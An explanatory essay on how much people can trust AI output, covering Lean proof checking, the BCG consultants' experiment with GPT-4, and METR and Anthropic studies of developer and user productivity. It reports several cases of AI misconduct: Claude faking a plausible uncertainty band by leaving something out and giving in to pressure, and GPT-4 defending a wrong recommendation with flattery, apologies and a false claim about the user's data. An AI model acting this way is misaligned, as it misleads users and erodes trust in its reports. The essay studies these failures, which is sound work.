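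The benchmark is a limited guide to research. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, and each agent had a single run. A well-posed problem with one numerical answer also doesn't allow the kind of faking Schwartz met, where Claude produced a plausible uncertainty band by leaving something out. Even in this benchmark, two of the prompts did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

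Someone must also choose the problem. In a follow-up, *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. These were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

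### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians can use a proof assistant for part of the checking. The most popular is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes both a theorem and its proof as code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's core program, the kernel, does this checking. The check is independent even when a model wrote the proof, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof.

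The user no longer has to read the proof, but still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying zero is a limiting-case check that finds the error here in seconds.

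Lean would accept that false statement as valid code but reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised theorem is harder to notice, because its proof passes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper's main theorem is Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the code passed could easily think Lean had checked the conjecture.

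Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, has a short final statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

The remaining checks are more mechanical. Someone has to compile the code. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* adds that a file can assume extra axioms, or contain the word "sorry", which marks a step left unproved. A Lean command lists the axioms behind a theorem. A non-expert can run these checks on a project of ordinary size, but judging the statement takes someone who knows the mathematics and can read Lean.

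Mathematicians have begun to use the same method on their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can follow to verify their own papers. Physicists can't leave as much of the checking to Lean, because it could confirm the algebra in a paper like Schwartz's but not that the approximations suit real collisions.

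Papers without a formal proof still need a careful reader. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. In TheoPhysEval, GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and it carried through the rest. A reader with limited time should start with the results that support the most other work, such as the factorization formula in Schwartz's paper.

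## Consultants who used a model on a task it got wrong

Schwartz became suspicious of Claude's plots because he knew the physics. Expert knowledge gave less protection to a group of management consultants in 2023. Many of them accepted a wrong answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 to the kind of problem their own firm gives job applicants. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results don't show what current models can do. They are still useful because the researchers randomly chose who got the model and knew the right answer in advance.

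### Shoes and a business case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The paper was first released in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026. About a third of the consultants worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Good work counted towards their bonuses.

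About half of the consultants, 385 people, invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps, from listing ten ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 did this kind of work well from simple prompts. The other 373 consultants worked on a single business case, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
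| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last one | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Business case: coherence of the note, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 raised quality by about a third, and the consultants who had scored lower on a warm-up task improved the most. Business-school students graded the work. Design students with footwear experience later regraded it without knowing who had used AI and found a slightly larger gain.

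On the business case, the two groups of consultants with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time on average, compared with about 84% for those without it.

The consultants with GPT-4 also finished each case about nine minutes sooner, but they made 19 more wrong recommendations per hundred. That is about 48 minutes saved for each extra wrong recommendation. A company that invests in the wrong brand loses far more than 48 minutes of a consultant's time is worth, so the case was an unsuitable task for GPT-4.

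Prompt training raised quality a little on the shoe tasks, but on the business case the trained consultants were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 without training. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, so the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign that the training helped on the case. The trained group also finished the case almost five minutes sooner, which is harder to attribute to chance. The training taught them how to use the model effectively, which is different from knowing when not to use it. Perhaps it made them more willing to hand the work over.

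### How to build a case that misleads

The case was about a fictional clothing company with three brands, one each for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with people at the company.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues adapted the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews. Its spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. The researchers tested and revised the case over several rounds until GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand even when it had the instructions, data and interviews together.

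An invented example shows how such a case works. A bakery company sells bread, cakes and coffee.

| Product | Last year | This year | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | €50 million | €52 million | 4% |
| Cakes | €30 million | €32 million | 7% |
| Coffee | €10 million | €14 million | 40% |

Cakes are the better bet, although the spreadsheet makes coffee look like the obvious choice. Halfway through an interview about staffing, the head of finance mentions that the company bought a chain of kiosks in the spring, which sold €5 million of coffee. Without the kiosks, coffee sales fell from €10 million to €9 million. Every figure in the spreadsheet is correct, but nothing in it shows that the coffee figure needs adjusting. A model that ranks the products by growth and then searches the interviews for supporting quotations will find some, because managers usually speak well of whatever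 seems to be growing.

It is hard to find the mistake in an answer like this by reading it. The numbers match the file, the quotations are real, and the reasoning follows from the numbers. In the BCG experiment, graders who were consultants and business students scored each note for coherence without knowing which brand was right. Wrong notes written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, while wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored around 7 after adjusting for differences between participants. Correct notes written without AI averaged just under 6. Someone choosing the most coherent note would therefore often have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a correct one written without AI.

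The consultants had a good chance to notice the model's mistake. They had just solved a similar case without AI, about the same company's shops and website but with a different spreadsheet and set of interviews. Those with GPT-4 also had time to check, since on average they used only about half of their hour. The researchers conclude that the consultants relied too heavily on the model. The early finishes fit that explanation but don't prove it.

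The researchers used only one misleading case, and they chose it because GPT-4 failed on it, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how often AI harms consulting work in general. Still, the experiment showed that trained professionals can go along with a model's wrong answer even when they have the evidence in front of them and their bonuses are at stake.

### What happened when consultants objected

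Some of the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, studied the records of these conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they logged 4,339 prompts and followed 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers.

Those two numbers would mean that each of the 72 consultants wrote about 60 prompts in around half an hour, which seems unlikely. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244, the same as the number of consultants who had GPT-4 for the business case. Most likely the prompts came from all 244, at about 18 each, and 72 of them challenged the model. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged it.

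According to Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, the consultants checked facts, pointed out flaws and pushed back, as a sensible reviewer would. Walsh reports that GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support the same recommendation. When a consultant persisted, it added apologies, compliments and promises of greater effort, but still recommended the same brand. After further questions, its replies used a wider mix of logical argument, claims to credibility and friendly "we" language. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by the statement that "you did not provide any financial data".

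In the bakery example, a user might ask whether the model had allowed for the kiosks. In a reply of the kind Walsh describes, the model would thank the user for a sharp observation, apologise for not mentioning the kiosks earlier, add a table of profit margins by product, and recommend coffee. The apology and new table may make the user feel that the model has dealt with the point, but the growth figure still includes the €5 million.

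The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and one of them, Hila Lifshitz, attributes it to a design meant to encourage adoption and keep users engaged. The conversation records can't establish that, because they show what GPT-4 wrote but not why its makers trained it as they did. Downes (2026), an education writer, suggests more simply that the model imitates how people respond when asked to validate an answer. The researchers also didn't give some consultants a model that replied more plainly, so the records don't show how many would have changed their minds if the replies had been shorter and less flattering.

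Other experiments, on different kinds of question, make an effect on users plausible. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with professional canvassers and champion debaters, among others, across 18,978 conversations. The models were more persuasive, and much of their advantage came from how much information they supplied and how fast. After coaching, the human experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length. When the consultants challenged GPT-4, it also responded first by supplying more information.

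People also seem to resist less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a person and others believed it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The questions were matters of opinion, so the effect may be weaker when the user can look something up.

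### Why a challenge in the same conversation is not an independent check

Ferrazzi and Smith argue that a review is not fully independent when it takes place in the same conversation that produced the answer.

First, the same model is checking the answer. If GPT-4 failed to connect a remark in an interview with a figure in the spreadsheet, asking "Are you sure?" adds no information that would help it do so. Second, the context now contains the first recommendation and all the arguments for it, so defending it is a natural continuation, much as models built on their own wrong attempts in the experiments on split requests. Opening a new conversation solves only the second problem.

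A check is informative only if right and wrong answers tend to give different results. Suppose a user thinks a recommendation has a 60% chance of being right, and that the model, when challenged, repeats a right recommendation 90% of the time and a wrong one 85% of the time. These numbers are invented, though the 85% is loosely based on the BCG records.

> P(right, given that the model repeats it) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 61%

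Perhaps ten minutes of argument has raised the user's confidence by one percentage point. Now suppose the user reads the interviews instead, and that this check passes 90% of right recommendations but only 20% of wrong ones.

> P(right, given that it survives the interviews) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87%

A user who takes the longer, firmer reply as a sign of quality does worse than the first calculation suggests, because their confidence rises by much more than one point.

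A model that changes its answer was not necessarily wrong the first time. It may have given in to pressure, as Claude did with Schwartz. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) treats rejecting a valid correction and accepting a false one as two faults to test for separately. With either fault, the model's reply depends partly on how the user pushes back.

Questions in the same conversation are useful if they ask for something the user can check elsewhere. For example, a user can ask "Which remarks in the interviews would change these growth figures?" and compare the resulting list with the file. Asking "Is this right?" only gets another opinion from the same source. Walsh reports similar advice from the researchers, who recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral, academic replies, and having other AI systems criticise the output.

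### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The consultants would have done better to recognise before they started that the case was unsuitable for the model. Several signs might have warned them, and the experiment can be used to test each one.

| Possible sign | What it would have suggested about the case |
| --- | --- |
| The task is hard for a person | Nothing useful. The researchers made the case and the shoe tasks about equally complex, and 84.5% of consultants solved the case unaided |
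| The model does neighbouring work badly | The wrong conclusion. GPT-4 was good at the persuasive writing in the same note |
| The model expresses doubt | Probably the wrong conclusion. Its replies stayed confident under challenge |
| The draft looks weak | The wrong conclusion. Graders found wrong notes written with GPT-4 more coherent than wrong notes written without it |
| There is one right answer, and a wrong one would look just as good | A warning, though it would also apply to many tasks that models do well |
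| A detail in one document can change the meaning of figures in another | A clear warning, but only to someone who had read the interviews |
| The model fails on a similar case with a known answer | Probably a warning, if someone had tried it |

People use the first four with each other. A colleague who writes a clear market analysis can usually add up the sales as well, and one who doesn't know enough to do a task will often say so. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers may likewise expect its abilities to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

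There is direct evidence that good results on one task often don't carry over to another in the same field. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that knowledge of the subject matter did not explain the variation. It recommends testing a model on the specific task, because good results in the same field can mislead. In the BCG case, quality varied even within one document, since GPT-4 could write the note well and still choose the wrong brand for it.

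Asking a model whether it can do a task helps only a little. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. A model's low estimate is therefore worth heeding, but a high one provides little reassurance.

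Human experts may be better than models at judging when a model will be wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments and asked human experts to rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the predictions that experts rated easier and more feasible, while the models' own confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who knows their field, but the experts were rating the questions themselves. The BCG case was feasible by that standard, so a consultant who rated it honestly would have seen no reason to expect the model to fail.

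The last two signs in the table both take work to find. Consultants could have read the interviews first, written down their own provisional answer, and compared it with GPT-4's. If the two disagreed, they could have looked for the fact that explained the difference. But by then they would have done most of the task. Consultants without AI needed only 38 minutes for the whole task, including writing the note, so a careful user might have saved little more than some typing time.

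Trying the model on a solved case adds less work per case if the user has many similar cases to do. A firm like BCG has old cases with known answers, and a consultant could give a model three or four of them with the original files. One failure would be a good reason for caution. A few successes would be weaker evidence that the model is reliable, because the crucial detail in the next case may be somewhere else.

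The researchers, too, had to run tests. They knew the right answer and were trying to write a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, but they needed several rounds of testing to be sure they had one. If they couldn't tell just by reading the case, a consultant seeing it for the first time was unlikely to be able to.

### What a newer model would change

One of Downes's two objections to the follow-up study is that the case may not have a correct answer, in which case GPT-4 was merely defending a reasonable view. The control group's results count against this. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the brand that the designers considered right, and people rarely agree that much on a matter of taste. But the consultants all worked for BCG, so "correct" here means correct by BCG's standards.

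The other objection, a strong one, is that the model is old and the case is no longer evidence of what models can't do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that a new model may bring any given task within AI's abilities. Their 2026 publication contains no rerun of the case, but a current model would very likely solve it, since all the necessary information is in two files and the best models now solve research problems in theoretical physics.

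The consultants' part in the result is less specific to the models of 2023. They accepted a wrong answer because it was well written and matched the spreadsheet, and newer models write better. Newer models will also be wrong less often, so users will see fewer failures and have less reason to open the interview file, much as Willison came to trust code he hadn't read. The GPT-4 records don't show whether newer models give up a wrong recommendation more easily.

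The experiment's age is mainly a reason for individual users to keep tasks that models have failed, as Willison does with programming tasks. A consultant whose model chose the wrong brand in 2023 could have saved the two files and the right answer, tried the task again on each new model, and written a harder one once a model chose correctly.

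## A timed trial of experienced developers

Dell'Acqua and colleagues could say how much time GPT-4 saved the consultants because they had timed everyone. Few professionals time their own work, so a programmer who says AI makes them faster is usually relying on an impression. In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit institute that studies what AI models can do, compared such impressions with measured times. It paid 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

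*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and can't be carried over to current ones.

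### How the trial worked

All 16 developers contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used the equivalent of a coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. On 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tool or none, and on the other 110 they could use no generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their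 working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers defined the tasks before they knew which ones they could use AI for. This avoids a weakness of studies that count lines of code or finished changes, because AI can raise both counts by writing wordier code or splitting a job into smaller parts.

By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. The developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The simple averages differ by 34%, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

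> log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the task allowed AI use and 0 if not. The 19% result corresponds to a β of about 0.174, because e^0.174 ≈ 1.19. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 min |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 min |
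| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 min |
| Measured | +19% | 119 min |

The 95% interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 people did them, so the uncertainty is probably greater for experienced developers in general.

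On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own time reports, so faulty timekeeping doesn't explain the result. The researchers also found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and no prompting in about a sixth of the recordings of tasks where it was allowed. Both behaviors would have made the two groups of tasks more alike and the measured effect smaller.

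### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They analysed 84 of those hours, leaving out recordings that were broken, showed cheating or didn't match the reported times. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

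On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Together they nearly equal the 19 extra minutes, even without counting time spent prompting. The developers saved time on writing code, but less than they spent on reviewing, waiting and prompting.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they had already spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing, and they still had the work to do. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid everything and wrote the code himself. Accepted changes also took extra work. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the model wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code.

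### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

One of the five factors is over-optimism. The developers could have stopped using the AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

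Another factor is how well the developers knew the work. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done often. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) for the first time estimated that he would have needed three more hours without AI. The trial found such self-estimates unreliable, but this one is consistent with the results of the timed tasks.

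The size of the projects also made the work harder for the models, which sometimes changed unrelated code that the developer then had to find and repair. The fourth cause was low reliability, as the rejected changes show.

The last cause is unwritten knowledge. A developer may know that an odd-looking line must stay because older data depend on it, but the model is given only the line. Developers can put some of this knowledge in an instruction file. Ruben Bloom, who worked on the LessWrong website's code in the trial, writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he lost time correcting the same small breaches of the project's conventions. He could have avoided many of them with stored instructions, which he admits he was too lazy to write.

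High standards probably matter as well, because maintainers of a mature project can reject code that works. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' solutions that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests.

### Would more practice have removed the slowdown?

Of the 16 developers, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Willison thinks the trial mainly captured people who were still on a learning curve that is much steeper than most expect. He points to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identifies this developer as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student, and reports a 38% speed-up for him.

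One developer's results can't show whether practice helps. The developers did about 15 tasks each. If Anthony did that many and his times varied as much as the group's, chance alone could have made his tasks with AI anywhere from 47% shorter to 87% longer. He may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to practice.

The rest of the data show no benefit from experience. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference, and developers didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours of use. This is decent evidence against a skill that people pick up in a week or two, but it can't rule out one that takes hundreds of hours, as Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, accepted in his reply to Willison.

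Rush also noted that some earlier studies found AI sped up developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's participants, so inexperience alone can't explain why this trial came out differently. Several of those studies used small, artificial programs, though, where skill with the tool may matter less. He added that long use of AI might make people worse at working without it. They would then appear to gain more from AI, even if they had become no faster with it.

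According to a comment on the blog thezvi, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users, and METR's staff thought they were reasonably skilled. The self-ratings are weak evidence of skill because the same developers misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points. The opinion of METR's staff is stronger evidence because the staff had watched the recordings.

In records of everyday use, success rises with experience, perhaps partly because people with poor results give up. In The Pragmatic Engineer's survey of about 200 engineers, those who had used AI tools for less than six months were more often negative about them, and many non-users had tried the tools, been disappointed and stopped.

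### A second trial with missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were becoming common. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) gives these estimates.

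| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, which fits Willison's view, but by the later trial they had better tools as well as more practice.

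The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 60% on four of them and by 5% on the other six. The average saving across all ten tasks is 27%, but if the developer submits only the six, the trial measures 5%.

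This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gives some evidence that they do, since AI slowed them down less on tasks where they had expected to save more time. METR therefore has good reason to think its second estimate is too low, though it can't tell from the data by how much.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. One developer completed none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI. Some had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

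The notes METR published through November 2026 include no newer trial of developers working with and without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot from that month, compares two models. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone gets the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI best. But no group worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves.

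### What users say they gain and lose

Workers now report much larger speed-ups than either trial measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. For the returning developers, even the favourable end of the interval was 38% less time, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Part of the difference may be real, because the models had improved and the trial lacked the tasks best suited to AI.

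Reported speedups depend partly on what people count. In minutes, an agent can build a chart that would have taken a researcher days by hand, but the researcher might never have spent those days on it. When METR asked people how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

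Some companies have tried using token spend, the amount of text an engineer's agents read and write, as a more objective measure. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared five weeks of token spend by 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, with the number of changes they saved to the company's code. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they saved only about 10% more changes. Among weeks with similar numbers of changes, token spend at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

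So token spend is a poor measure of output, but the spending that output doesn't explain isn't necessarily waste. JetBrains also surveyed its staff. In 89% of technical employees' reports on coding agents, the employee had used the agent that week for something besides coding, such as analysing data or planning.

Survey respondents also described how they had lost time. Of 67 usable answers, 49% described output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or of low quality. Another 24% described trouble with the tools themselves, such as outages and usage limits. Prompting, managing context and steering the agent came up in 21%, and checking the output in 18%. METR had measured much the same losses with older tools. But the people who complained of bad output reported saving as many hours as those who named other causes of lost time, so either the bad output wasted little of their time or they didn't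 subtract that time from the hours they reported saving.

The median saving they reported was 10 hours in the past week. In a 40-hour week, that means the work would otherwise have taken 50 hours, a saving of 20%. METR's developers believed they had saved the same share. The survey was anonymous, so Agarwal and colleagues couldn't compare anyone's estimate with that person's records. The estimate also leaves out extra work for other people. Of the 299 employees who answered a question about it, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected AI had written, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

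### What the developers could judge

METR's developers forecast the time individual tasks would take fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation with the measured times of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They also had a fair idea of where AI would help most, but they overestimated how much time it would save overall. On the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, of a third or more, AI didn't slow them down, but it didn't save them time either. A developer's sense of which tasks suit AI better therefore deserves more trust than their sense that AI is saving them time.

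Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for less time. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the JetBrains survey the hours people reported saving were almost unrelated to how mentally tiring they found the agents.

Ordinary practice does little to correct the error, because a developer never learns how long a task would have taken the other way. Careful records would help only slowly. If one developer's times varied as much as those in the trial, even after 100 tasks, half of them done with AI, chance alone could produce an apparent saving of 20%.

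## Usage records: what changes as people gain experience

A single developer would need to time many tasks to learn whether practice had made them better at working with AI, but a company that runs a model can look for the answer faster by comparing thousands of newcomers with thousands of experienced users. Anthropic published three studies of Claude users in February and March 2026. Two compare people by experience, and the third counts habits that the company associates with skilled use. Newcomers and experienced users clearly differ, but it is much harder to tell whether experience caused the differences.

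### Success after six months

*Learning curves*, the Economic Index report that Anthropic (2026) published in March, covers conversations from one week in February. It divides users into those who signed up at least six months earlier and everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. (The report's summary speaks of a 10% higher success rate, which appears to be the same gap in relative terms.)

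These users were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and they more often refined something with it over several exchanges instead of handing over the whole job. The kinds of request whose users had been using Claude longest, on average, included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up. Those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party.

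Equally skilled users could still differ in success if they did different tasks, so Anthropic compared users within the same narrowly defined task. The gap fell to about 3 points, or about 4 when the comparison also accounted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

| | Newer users | Longer-standing users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success at revising a manuscript | 80% | 83% |
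| Success at checking a sports score | 60% | 63% |
| Share of conversations about manuscripts | 50% | 60% |
| Overall success | 70% | 75% |

The longer-standing users do 3 points better at each task. The other 2 points of the overall gap arise because they spend more of their conversations on the task that Claude does better. Comparing users within each task removes those 2 points, but some of that difference may reflect skill, because a user who has learned to look up sports scores elsewhere has become better at choosing suitable tasks.

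### What the comparison can't remove

People with the same task may still differ in ways that Anthropic's controls don't measure. For example, a historian with a nearly finished book and a student with a rough first draft both want help revising a manuscript. People who signed up early may also be more technical, know more about their subject or write more clearly, and they might have done just as well on their first day.

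Dissatisfied users also quit, which raises the average success rate among those who stay. Suppose 100 people sign up and nobody ever improves. Half of them succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 80%, so the average is 70%. Within six months, 35 of the less successful users quit, but only 15 of the more successful ones. The 50 who remain average 74%. That is 4 points higher than a similar new group would average, which matches the gap Anthropic found with full controls. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see the people who signed up a year ago and left.

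Another weakness is how success is measured. Claude reads each conversation and judges whether it succeeded, a method Anthropic (2026) introduced in its January report, *Economic primitives*. Claude can't see what the user did with the answer. If a consultant accepted GPT-4's wrong choice of brand and thanked it, the conversation would probably count as a success.

Errors of this kind may affect the two groups unequally, which would make them matter more. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a small OpenAI model to judge whether conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot completed the user's task. On a sample weighted towards the rarer verdicts, two people agreed with each other on 62% of conversations, and the model's verdicts matched theirs on 52% and 39%. The researchers estimate 72% and 81% for an ordinary mix of conversations. In examples from another set of chats, they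 found that the model often marked a conversation incomplete because the user had no definite task and had typed only "Hi". The measure therefore partly reflected how concrete the request was. If Claude's judgements have the same bias, users who state their requests more clearly will seem more successful even when the answers are no better.

### Following the same people

Tracking individuals over time is the best way to separate learning from these other explanations. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users who first appeared between April and September 2024. Those who used Copilot on more than 25 days completed more tasks, wrote longer sentences and did more programming and professional writing than those who used it on ten days or fewer. But the heavy users already behaved differently at the start.

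Individuals changed little. Their sentences grew 6% to 10% longer during their time on the service, and their task completion rose by 0% to 2%. Changes in the whole population over the same months were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later had different habits. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

If Claude's users improved by a similar amount, learning would explain at most about half of Anthropic's 4-point gap. This estimate is rough because at least half of Copilot conversations early in the study were simple factual lookups, which leave a user little to learn. The researchers also followed people for six months at most, whereas Anthropic's experienced group had used Claude for at least six months.

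People's phrasing settles especially early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 139,535 conversations from 7,955 users of a free ChatGPT service in 2023 and 2024. It separated what each person asked for from the words around the request, such as "please" or "can you". Among the more persistent users, its fitted curves imply that after 20 conversations the average person had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most of that variety appeared in the first five conversations.

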